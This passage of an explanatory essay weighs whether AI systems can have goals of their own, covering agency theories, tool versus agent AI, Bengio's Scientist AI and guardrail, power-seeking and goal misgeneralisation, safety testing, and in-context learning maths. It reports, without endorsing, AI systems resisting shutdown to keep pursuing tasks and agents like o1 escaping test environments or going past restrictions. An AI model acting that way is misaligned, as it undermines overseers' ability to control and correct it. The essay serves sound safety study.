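Quantity helps most in areas with plenty to learn from, such as driving, programming or tax law. But the furniture maker has only one manager who asks for "the figures". A thousand copies of the model in other offices will never work with him, so the copy that does will have to learn what he means from the few times he asks.

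## The view that only living things have goals of their own

Sutton's kitchen robot would pursue a reward that its builder chose, and LeCun's machine would avoid discomforts that its engineers defined. Some biologists and philosophers think every computer program's goals come from people and always will. On their view, a chess program pursues checkmate, but the goal belongs to the people who wrote or use the program. They argue that a thing can have a goal of its own only if it has something at stake. Organisms do, because they die if they stop working to stay alive.

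Philosophers more often start from intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception of action in terms of intention and a standard theory that the agent's mental states and events cause intentional actions. It adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem capable of genuine agency. The biological view starts with one of these simpler beings, the bacterium.

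### Why a bacterium counts as an agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent.

The first is *individuality*, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this through chemical reactions that produce the membrane around them, and the membrane keeps the reactions going. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them.

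The second is *asymmetry*, which means that the system is the source of what it does. This is harder to define than it sounds. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it obey the same physics on the way down, and a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask which side changes the terms of the interaction. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

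dS/dt = F(S, E) under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E) under conditions Q

change in p = H(S), where p is some part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is one-sided, because for a while the system alone alters some of the conditions. The diver's leg muscles cause the change from standing on rock to falling freely, while the wet rock causes it for the person who slips.

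The third condition is *norms*, which means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium can fail in this sense, unlike a planet in orbit, because each of its reactions depends on others and would eventually stop without them. It needs sugar to keep them going, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. When it swims towards sugar, it is acting on a standard that comes from its own make-up.

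The first five verdicts below come from Barandiaran and colleagues. The last comes from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which applies the same conditions to language models.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
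| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

It is hard even to say what the system is in a language model. It could be the input text, the network that transforms the text, or the chips that run the network, and people have to keep all of it running. Developers chose the error measure that shaped the model, and a wrong answer does not threaten the model's existence. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. They accept that a harness brings a model closer to being the source of its actions, because the model can then plan, keep notes and respond to its own earlier output.

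They also say that a model doesn't notice its mistakes until somebody asks about them. That is now outdated, since models trained to reason at length often correct themselves unprompted. But this wouldn't change the conclusion, because developers also trained them to correct themselves.

Some founders of this view hold a slightly weaker version than its title suggests. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their three conditions never mention being alive. A self-sustaining network of habits could also set norms. They need something like this to explain human goals. On their account, the woman who leaves accounting for nursing gets her goals from maintaining an identity made of habits, interests and plans, not from trying to stay alive. This explains human goals more believably than survival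 alone, although a career change seems an odd way to maintain an identity. It also weakens the case against machines having their own goals, because it is unclear why software could never have self-sustaining habits.

### The argument from the screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that ordinary computer programs face a limit that no amount of data or computing power can remove. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

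1. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, and one use can't be deduced from another.
2. An algorithm can only work out what follows from categories and rules fixed in advance, openly or implicitly.
3. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use.
4. Organisms find new goals partly by discovering new uses, because goals, actions and uses keep giving rise to one another.
5. So an algorithm can't find new goals as organisms do.

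People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but a screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. A planning program given only the fact that screwdrivers turn screws will fail if asked to open the paint, because that fact implies nothing about lids. If the program is also told that a screwdriver is stiff and has a thin, flat tip, that such a tip fits under a lid, and that a stiff bar can lever a lid up, it can find the new use without anyone having listed it.

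Roli and colleagues accept this. They say a program could work out that an engine block will crack a coconut if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. But they think this use would already have been implicit in the program's categories, so it wouldn't be truly new.

This makes the first step much less of a problem for machines. Surely nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but a program needs only a good list of properties. A hundred yes-or-no properties can describe 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) kinds of object, and nobody has listed those either. If a use that follows from an object's properties doesn't count as new, then people rarely discover new uses themselves, since a screwdriver opens a paint can because of its shape and stiffness.

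They reply that a program's world is like a box of LEGO, whose bricks combine in a vast number of ways but only at the joints the maker designed. A person can also cut the bricks and tape them together. This is a good criticism of a program that represents only standard bricks, but it is weaker against one that represents them as pieces of plastic that can be cut and stuck together.

The second step fits old-fashioned planning programs better than neural networks, which form many of their categories during training. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey, says that robots must learn for themselves what their surroundings allow them to do, which gives them a world model. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) describes how an agent can infer these possible actions from its limited senses, then choose the one with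 the highest predicted usefulness and confidence. Both papers show that an algorithm need not start with a list of uses, though neither shows that a machine would improvise as well as a person in an unfamiliar garage.

Roli and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that a network's design and training data still implicitly limit its categories, and that designers choose what the training maximises. But genes and sense organs limit people's categories too, and people still find new uses for things. The point about designers may be right, but who sets the goal is a separate question from whether a program can discover that a screwdriver can open a tin of paint.

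They also concede that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, though the process never ends. A person's learning never ends either. If a machine could keep extending its own model, the model would never be complete, but it wouldn't be fixed either.

They use mathematics to support their case, quoting Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, describing research as stumbling around a dark room until one finds the light switch. They say such insight is not algorithmic. But OpenAI's models, which run on ordinary computers, have since produced new mathematics. The objection that the models' proofs were already implicit in the axioms applies equally to Wiles's proof.

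The fourth step is plausible but incomplete. Someone who discovers that a screwdriver can carve soft wood may take up carving. But people also find new goals through arguments, friendships and bereavements, so a machine that never discovered a new use for a tool might still acquire new goals in another way.

### Borrowed goals

The remaining claim is that machines don't want anything. Johannes Jaeger, one of the three, gives it more weight in a later paper. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that programs only imitate agency, and he would like people to stop using the term "AI agent". He also counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, which none of the four definitions of AGI discussed earlier does. By his definition, a machine that did every job in the economy on request would not be generally intelligent.

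One of Jaeger's reasons is that a program doesn't need to maintain itself. A bacterium has to spend energy to persist, but people can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how it works. This contrast holds only for active bacteria, since laboratories routinely freeze bacteria and revive them years later. An active bacterium does its own maintenance, while engineers and a power company do it for an active program. That difference is real, but a patient on a ventilator also depends on engineers and a power company, and she may still want very much to see her grandchildren. Jaeger could reply that her cells are still maintaining themselves, but it isn't obvious how that is relevant to her wanting to see her grandchildren.

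His other main reason is that a program's goals always come from outside, in its instructions, data and training target, whereas nobody told a bacterium to stay alive. But natural selection shaped the bacterium, and training can shape a network in ways that nobody intended. For example, an agent that a company trains to repair web shops might come to prefer faults that are quick to fix, even when a customer asks for something else. Neither the company nor the customer would have wanted that, so Jaeger has to say either that the goal still came from outside or that it isn't really a goal.

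The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid this problem in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He describes three ways to predict what a thing will do: from physics, from what it was designed to do, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Only the last is practical against a good chess program, which we assume wants to win and will see the strong moves. Dennett holds that a thing has goals in the ordinary sense if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, and that there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

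This doesn't make everything an agent in any interesting sense. Roli and colleagues mention a dot of red light at a San Francisco museum that moves away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. Saying that the dot "moves away from hands" predicts its behavior as well as saying that it "wants to escape". No such short description can replace talk of goals for the chess program, or for an agent that has been repairing a web shop for six hours.

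The weakness of Dennett's view is that prediction may tell us which goal an action serves without telling us whose goal it is. The best way to predict a defence lawyer in court is to assume that she wants her client to go free, though she may privately hope he doesn't. Dennett could answer that we should watch her outside court as well. That seems right, and it gives us a way to separate borrowed goals from a machine's own without examining its chemistry. If the web-shop agent stops as soon as the owner tells it to, the goal was probably on loan. If it keeps finding ways to continue after every instruction to stop, and nothing else it was asked to do explains this, the goal looks more like its own. (Researchers have also begun to watch what models do when nobody gives them a task.)

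Barandiaran and Almendros accept that philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "agent" should mean. But some of the evidence goes against Jaeger's 2023 claim that there are "no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct", meaning that a program can't deal with ambiguity. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his doubts about agency, report that models explain jokes and have passed the older tests of common sense.

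### Machines with something to lose

If the trouble is that machines have nothing at stake, engineers could try to build machines that do. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors. Homeostasis is the process that keeps a body's conditions, such as its temperature, within the range it needs to survive. The robots would evaluate events by how they affect their own condition. Man and Damasio hoped this would give robots something like feelings, and so a reason of their own to prefer one outcome to another.

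On this view, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is far from having goals of its own. A flat battery does it no lasting harm, and its designers chose the charge level at which it turns back. LeCun's machine has a similar problem, because engineers could delete "damage" from its list of discomforts and it would run as before. A soft robot that tears when it misjudges a sharp edge is closer, since its mistakes affect what it can do next. Barandiaran and colleagues require this kind of feedback, in which a system benefits or suffers from its own actions, and exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. But unlike a bacterium, the soft robot doesn't rebuild itself from materials around it.

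Software might have goals of its own without having a body. For example, a program could sell translations and use the money to rent the computer it runs on. If it missed a payment, the hosting company would delete it for good. Its income would keep it running, which would let it keep earning, and it would change its prices and customers to sustain both. Such a program seems to come close to meeting the definition in *Defining Agency*, which allows for agents that aren't alive. Jaeger would presumably object that people wrote the code and built the computer.

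The program might be difficult for its owner to switch off, whether or not it actually *has* a goal of surviving. Roli and colleagues warn that an AGI able to choose its own goals would by definition not be aligned with ours, and that people might be unable to control it. "By definition" is too strong, since a machine could choose to care about people. But an engineer who gives a machine a stake in its own survival also gives it a reason to resist anyone who threatens that survival.

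### What would count against the view

Roli and colleagues describe a possible test in which a robot must open a coconut. The coconut won't break when thrown against a wall, and the only tool in the room is an engine block that the robot uses as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and find that it has a hard, sharp corner. But they ask how it would determine that this matters and that the block's ability to slide left doesn't. If success takes several such discoveries, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer until the coconut opens. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck or with the answer already built in.

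A robot with a good world model might do much better, because it could imagine dropping the coconut on the corner before trying it. To make the test fair, researchers would have to agree in advance on what counts as building in the answer. For example, they could remove every case of someone cracking something against a hard edge from the training data, then give the robot dozens of such problems. If it regularly solved them, the claim that algorithms can't improvise would be false. If defenders of the claim then said that the solutions must have been implicit in the robot's categories, no result could count against the claim.

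The claim that machines have no goals of their own is harder to test. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from true agency, and they defend their account mainly by saying that it explains more about organisms. Because the view makes goals depend on how a thing maintains itself, no behaviour could refute it. A machine that met all three conditions wouldn't refute it either, because it would count as an agent. Jaeger even expects that AGI, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. Biologists could still decide that the three conditions are a poor way to sort living things, and Barandiaran and colleagues say they would revise their definition if evidence and models called for it. But for computers, the view is more like a proposal about how to use the word "goal" than a forecast.

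### Whether it matters to someone a machine harms

Roli and colleagues argue that no machine will want anything, so they think fears of AGI as a threat to humanity's future are greatly exaggerated. They still worry about what existing algorithms do to society. They write that "it is not Skynet, but Facebook, that will probably kill us in the end," and they call for regulation.

Lacking goals of its own doesn't make something harmless. A flu virus outside a cell does nothing to maintain itself, so by the three conditions it has no goals, yet flu kills many people and new strains get around vaccines. The computer in *WarGames* nearly started a nuclear war without wanting anything in Jaeger's sense. If an agent empties someone's bank account while following a badly worded instruction, the victim loses the same amount whether the goal was the agent's own, its user's or only an imitation of one.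 To prevent such losses, engineers need to know what the agent will do and how to stop it, and Dennett's kind of prediction is more useful for that than a theory of metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly argue that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics tend to assume the main danger is other people taking the machines too seriously, and so overlook what the machines can do.

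The question might matter more to her when she asks who should pay. Jaeger says responsibility lies with people, because machines have no agency. On that view, a company couldn't escape blame by saying its software made its own decision. A court could reach the same result without settling whether machines have goals, just as courts already make owners pay for damage done by their dogs. Dennett, who was willing to say machines have goals, also wanted strict rules for them. Jaeger approvingly quotes his warning that counterfeit people are at least as serious a problem as counterfeit money.

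## The view that general AI needs no goals of its own

Jaeger doubts that a computer could ever have goals of its own. Other researchers think a computer might well acquire some, but they think a general AI could do its work without them and would be safer.

### Answers without actions

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI. He thought it simply assumed that AGI would be an agent. His example of software that isn't an agent, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It plans routes far better than he does, but it isn't trying to get him to take any of them, so it has no reason to trick him.

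Karnofsky called such software a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it and its likely effects. If a web shop's checkout page broke, a tool would list a few possible repairs and what each might disrupt, and the owner would pick one. He thought nearly all software could work as tools, and that people should expect AGI to do so too.

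People still have to check a tool AI's answers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites Stuart Armstrong's worry that a tool's summary may leave out a drawback people would care about. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may be to put the tool in charge. If a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to keep the shop running all year, "let this program run it" could really be the highest-scoring plan. The owner can refuse, but the second-best plan would cost more.

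A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. The first popular chatbots were much like Karnofsky's tools, since they wrote suggestions and people decided what to do with them. The same model becomes an agent when developers add software that carries out its suggestions.

### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes general AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate and another design circuit boards, while others develop new services. If the furniture maker needed help with its unusual invoices, a development service would build an invoicing service. The collection could learn any job without any part of it needing to choose its own goals or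 keep learning as it worked.

The products would include agents for tasks that call for them. In an EA Global talk published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services", his name for the idea, serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

His best example is translation. A very good translator has to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but its only task is to turn one text into another, and that task ends once the whole text is translated. So broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. That point has held up well, but he also expected generality to come from many specialised systems, which now looks less accurate because a single model translates, writes programs and plans projects.

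### How Scientist AI would answer a question

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has the most detailed proposal for a general AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. Their "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have few means to act and no preferences. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it.

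Suppose an insurer asks whether a warehouse roof leaks, and the training data include a tenant's email complaining that it does. A language model learns from the email how people write about leaking roofs. Scientist AI would instead record the fact that the tenant *wrote* that the roof leaks. It would treat "the roof leaks" as a separate statement that might explain the email, and estimate its probability with Bayes' rule:

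P(leak | email) = P(email | leak) × P(leak) ÷ P(email)

If one such roof in five leaks, and a tenant would send this email 80% of the time about a leaking roof and 10% of the time about a sound one, the probability of a leak is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If the email came instead from a roofing company looking for work, which would send it 80% of the time about a leaking roof and 60% of the time about a sound one, the probability would be only 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.48), or 25%. The system would be working out why somebody wrote the words, not learning to write them itself. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop it from picking up human drives, such as self-preservation, from what it reads.

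Exact calculation is impossible for most real questions, so a neural network would approximate the answer. A component called the Explainer would help by proposing other relevant statements, such as "it rained heavily on Monday" or "the tenant wants a lower rent". The network would estimate how likely each one is, and people could read the statements to see where the answer came from.

The rule for training matters even more. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing that happens as a result of an answer affect the training of the system that gave it. Suppose instead that a forecasting system is rewarded whenever its published forecasts come true. It predicts that a small bank will fail, customers read this and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Training would then reinforce self-fulfilling forecasts, even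 though nobody intended the system to cause bank failures. Under the rule, developers could still add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but only as another fact to explain.

Scientist AI would therefore lack both features of the popular picture of general AI. It would have no goals of its own, and it would not learn while in use, because each version would stay fixed until its developers trained the next.

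For tasks that require action, separate code would act. The predictor would estimate the probability that each proposed action or answer would cause harm, and the code would block any whose probability exceeded a set limit. Developers could also use this guardrail with other companies' agents.

### The mathematical case for it

The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical safety argument. Its main result has this form:

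probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts to favour some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

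These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a catastrophe would take many wrong answers that all fit together, such as repeatedly judging the steps of an attack to be safe. That seems reasonable for the harms they consider. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards such a pattern. This is less convincing, because training can strengthen an unrewarded pattern that happens to accompany something useful. A network that predicts schemers well needs some kind of model of scheming, and the argument would be stronger with experiments showing that this model never affects the network's own answers.

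LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions, and says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-rewriting step must achieve, but don't give a finished method for it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that even a successful version would fail in the same kinds of ways as agents.

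Someone could turn a general AI with no goals of its own into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves, and think preventing it will take laws and treaties as well as guardrails.

### Why companies build agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic reason and a technical one for turning tool AIs into agents. The economic reason is that people slow machines down. If a program takes ten minutes to plan a repair and its owner takes ten more to approve the plan, a program a hundred times faster only cuts the total from 20 minutes to just over 10. People can also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of humans and programs, the humans once added a lot, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided the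 games.

The technical argument against this view is that agents can learn more efficiently because they can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is true if the agent has learned when not to act, but the argument is only about how well the system performs. A company that lost its customer database through an agent's mistake might accept a slower tool.

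Karnofsky had heard a version of the competitive argument by 2012. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent to win a race would probably ignore theories of safe agents too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That may be right, but security measures don't make tools more competitive.

By 2026 Gwern's prediction looked good. OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks lasting several hours, and "AI scientist" had come to mean nearly the opposite of Bengio's design. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out research on its own, from the first idea to the finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. The British funding agency ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that propose hypotheses, test them in automated laboratories and use the results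 to start again. LawZero itself is now researching how to extend Scientist AI into agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a supplement to a book on AI risk, attributes the trend to user demand for agents and the business case for building them.

But these agents work towards goals that people give them. The furniture maker would pay for an agent that did the accounts without supervision, but would cancel the subscription if it chose to work on something else instead. Competition gives companies a strong reason to build machines that act, but much less reason to build machines that choose their own goals.

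### Whether a given goal can be dangerous

The fictional computer HAL killed most of its crew while pursuing goals that people had set, and philosophers have developed the same worry more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

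Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts, a machine could be superb at planning without grasping them or caring about them, so its intelligence wouldn't necessarily make it give up a pointless goal such as counting sand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. The man's preference is bizarre, but he could still be excellent at arranging his appointments to satisfy it. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce.

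The second part of the argument is that the same subgoals are useful for very different final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep others from changing their goals. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading, because most people file a tax return to avoid trouble with everything else they want, without having a drive to file one. Similarly, an agent that has to keep a web shop running until December has a reason to avoid being switched off in March, even if it has no fear of death, because it couldn't then repair anything in April.

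### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, a robot at closing time can let a guard switch it off, or it can stay on and then go to the charger, the workbench or the window. Suppose its reward depends only on which of these four situations it ends up in, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.

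There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. In six of them, being off gets the 4, so a robot that maximises its reward lets the guard switch it off. In the other 18, the robot can reach the 4 only by staying on. So it avoids the switch under 75% of the possible assignments, although none of them rewards survival itself. If staying on led to nine places instead of three, the figure would be 90%. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in decision problems with certain symmetries, the best policy keeps more options open under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

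The theorem has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem, because it depends on counting every possibility equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and they could pick one of the six assignments under which the robot accepts being switched off. The theorem also describes perfect maximisers, and a trained network isn't one. Drexler points out that in reinforcement learning the reward is a signal that developers use to shape a system, and needn't be something the system tries to get. Keeping options open also needn't hurt anyone, since a robot may stay on just to look out of the window.

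Drexler also uses Bostrom's first thesis to argue against his second. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a small goal, such as translating one sentence. It would gain nothing from pursuing subgoals like surviving until next week or buying more computers. Bostrom's argument applies to long-term goals, and Drexler thinks nearly all practical work can be divided into short-term tasks.

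This is probably the best reply to Bostrom, and it suggests that engineers should give agents short assignments with clear endings. But customers also ask for things like higher profits, which have no natural end. Drexler himself warns that a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Small tasks can go wrong too. If Anyone Builds It describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and in some of the incidents of 2026 agents also went past restrictions to finish ordinary assignments.

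### Goals that nobody chose

A system can also end up with a goal that neither it nor its developers chose. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but the wrong behaviour when conditions change.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that runs and jumps past obstacles, and it gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had kept its abilities in the new levels, but it seemed to have learned the goal "go right" instead of "get the coin". The mistake became less common when the researchers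 varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels.

One could call this a habit rather than a goal, but the distinction hardly matters for a small network in a simple game. More importantly, no number of tests with the coin on the right would have revealed the problem, because the agent had learned something that fitted the reward in every case its developers had shown it. The failure involved no deception or later change in what the agent had learned.

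### What lasting learning would do to safety tests

A machine can be dangerous even if its weights are fixed and people chose its goal. If it also retained what it learned during use, that would add a separate problem, because the system in use would no longer be the one its developers tested.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent tests on a model and finds no serious failures. If the true rate of serious failures is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The company can be fairly confident that the model fails seriously less than once in a thousand uses, if the weights stay fixed and the tests resemble real use.

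If the model learned permanently from its work and copies were put in a thousand offices, there would be a thousand different models after a month. The old test result would not strictly apply to any of them, and repeating the tests on each would take three million runs. Most of the copies would probably be fine, since a month of handling late invoices is unlikely to make a model sabotage its work. But the company would be relying on that judgment instead of on its tests. If the copies also shared what they learned, as Patel imagines, the company would have only one model to retest, but a bad lesson from one office could reach all the others.

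Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, so a frozen guardrail could eventually stop being adequate for an agent that kept learning. The developers would have to retrain the guardrail or limit how much the agent could change between tests.

(A harness that saves notes raises a milder version of the problem. Notes can change how an agent behaves, but people can read and delete them much more easily than they can inspect billions of weights.)

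### What self-chosen goals would add

The ability to revise final goals would also weaken the assumption that an agent will keep pursuing the same goals. When an agent has done a company's accounts honestly for a year, its employer expects it to continue, partly because it still seems to be working for the company. If the agent can adopt new final goals, its record shows only how well it pursued the old ones. Its skills would carry over to the new goals, just as the CoinRun agent's jumping did.

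Capable agents may not revise their goals often. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has good reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He describes four exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others care what they are. It might already want to change, for example to become more compassionate. Or it might drop a goal that takes a lot of resources to store and rarely matters.

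The popular picture therefore includes only one of two opposite dangers. A machine may abandon good goals, or it may protect bad ones by resisting engineers who try to correct them. The safest machine would presumably let the right people change its goals but not change them by itself. A machine that freely chose its own goals would be less predictable, though the freedom might be an improvement if it had started with terrible goals.

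A machine that could learn without training and choose its own goals would be the hardest to test, because its developers would have to predict both what it would learn and what goals it would choose as a result.

### The reply that people control what machines may do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think such arguments pay too little attention to the people around the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that a system can do great damage only if it has the access to do so. Organisations normally give that access gradually, so a machine that would seize the world's steel to fill an order for paperclips would have mishandled smaller orders long before anyone put it in charge of a steelworks.

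Companies can limit an agent's permissions, monitor what it does, keep records for auditors and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other risky technology. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these controls rather than on the machine having good goals. They accept that a system might behave well only until it had power, but regard this as an engineering problem to work on during development and use.

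Their argument works very well against a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people mean. It is weaker against goal misgeneralisation, because the CoinRun agent would have passed every small trial in which the coin was on the right. It also depends on companies being patient, and a company in a hurry will want to remove Gwern's ten-minute wait for approval.

Gradually trusting a machine with more is harder to justify if it keeps learning, but still possible. The furniture maker will probably let its new employee make bank transfers after a year, even though she will have changed by then and could someday decide to rob the company. This is reasonable because people change fairly slowly, employers have long experience of how they go wrong, and she is only one person. Nobody has comparable experience with a machine that keeps learning, and one bad update could reach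 a thousand accounts offices overnight. Ordinary safeguards would still help, especially a limit on how much money each copy of the machine can transfer without a person's approval.

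## How well models learn a new task with fixed weights

Today's models learn on the job mostly from what is in their context windows, while their weights stay fixed. The best models now learn short games with unfamiliar rules in fewer moves than people do. It is much less clear that they would learn accounting work as quickly. How much a model can learn on the job partly determines how closely a company has to watch it.

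### How examples can do the work of training

Machine learning researchers have traditionally thought of learning as a change in the weights, so it isn't obvious that in-context learning counts as learning. A case simple enough to work out by hand provides a good argument that it does.

Suppose a learner sees two examples, an input of 1 with an output of 2 and an input of 2 with an output of 4, and has to predict the output for an input of 3. It uses a model with a single weight, *w*, which predicts *w* times the input. Training starts with *w* at 0, so both predictions are 0, which is too low by 2 and by 4. If the error is half the sum of the squared misses, its slope is

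−(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10

With a step size of 0.2, one training step gives a new weight of 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2. The model now predicts 2 × 3 = 6, which is right.

An attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in the context, can reach the same answer without changing any weight. In a simplified version called linear attention, the layer multiplies the new input by each example's input to decide how much that example counts. It then multiplies this by the example's output, adds up the results and scales the total:

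0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

This is the same sum in a different order. Training adds up the examples first, stores the result as a weight and multiplies by 3 at the end, while the attention layer does the whole calculation at once and stores nothing. The layer also contains no rule about doubling. If the example outputs are 3 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, it predicts 9, because its calculation gets the tripling from the examples.

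The step size is one of the layer's fixed weights, and it happens to suit these inputs. Given inputs of 1 and 3 with outputs of 2 and 6, the layer would predict 8 for a new input of 2, but the correct answer is 4. Several layers with a smaller step size would do better, because each could take another step towards the right weight.

Von Oswald and colleagues described this correspondence in 2023, and they and others found that small, simplified models trained on such problems behave roughly as if they were taking training steps. Full-sized language models are more complicated, with many blocks that each contain an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved that adding examples to the context has exactly the same effect on a block's output as leaving them out and changing that network's weights in a certain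 way.

Suppose attention passes on the number 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the network multiplies whatever it gets by 4. With the examples, the output is 12. To get 12 without them, the weight would have to be 6, so the examples have the same effect as adding 2 to the weight. Real networks handle long lists of numbers at once, and the formula for them is

change in *W* = (*W* *d*) *a*ᵀ ÷ |*a*|²

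where *W* is the table of weights, *a* is what attention passes on without the examples, and *d* is the difference the examples make to it. With the numbers above, this gives 4 × 1 × 2 ÷ 2² = 2.

The proof covers many stacked blocks, so it applies to large models, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. The model produces the output that a change to its weights would have produced, while the weights themselves stay fixed. The result also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which learns nothing useful from examples. Dherin and colleagues proved an exact match with ordinary training only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, and they say that proving one for general networks appears mathematically infeasible.

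It still seems fair to call in-context learning real learning, since the system infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new case. But nobody has shown that a large model works out the rules of a game by anything like the training step above, so researchers have to test large models to find out how well they learn in context.

### From coloured grids to games

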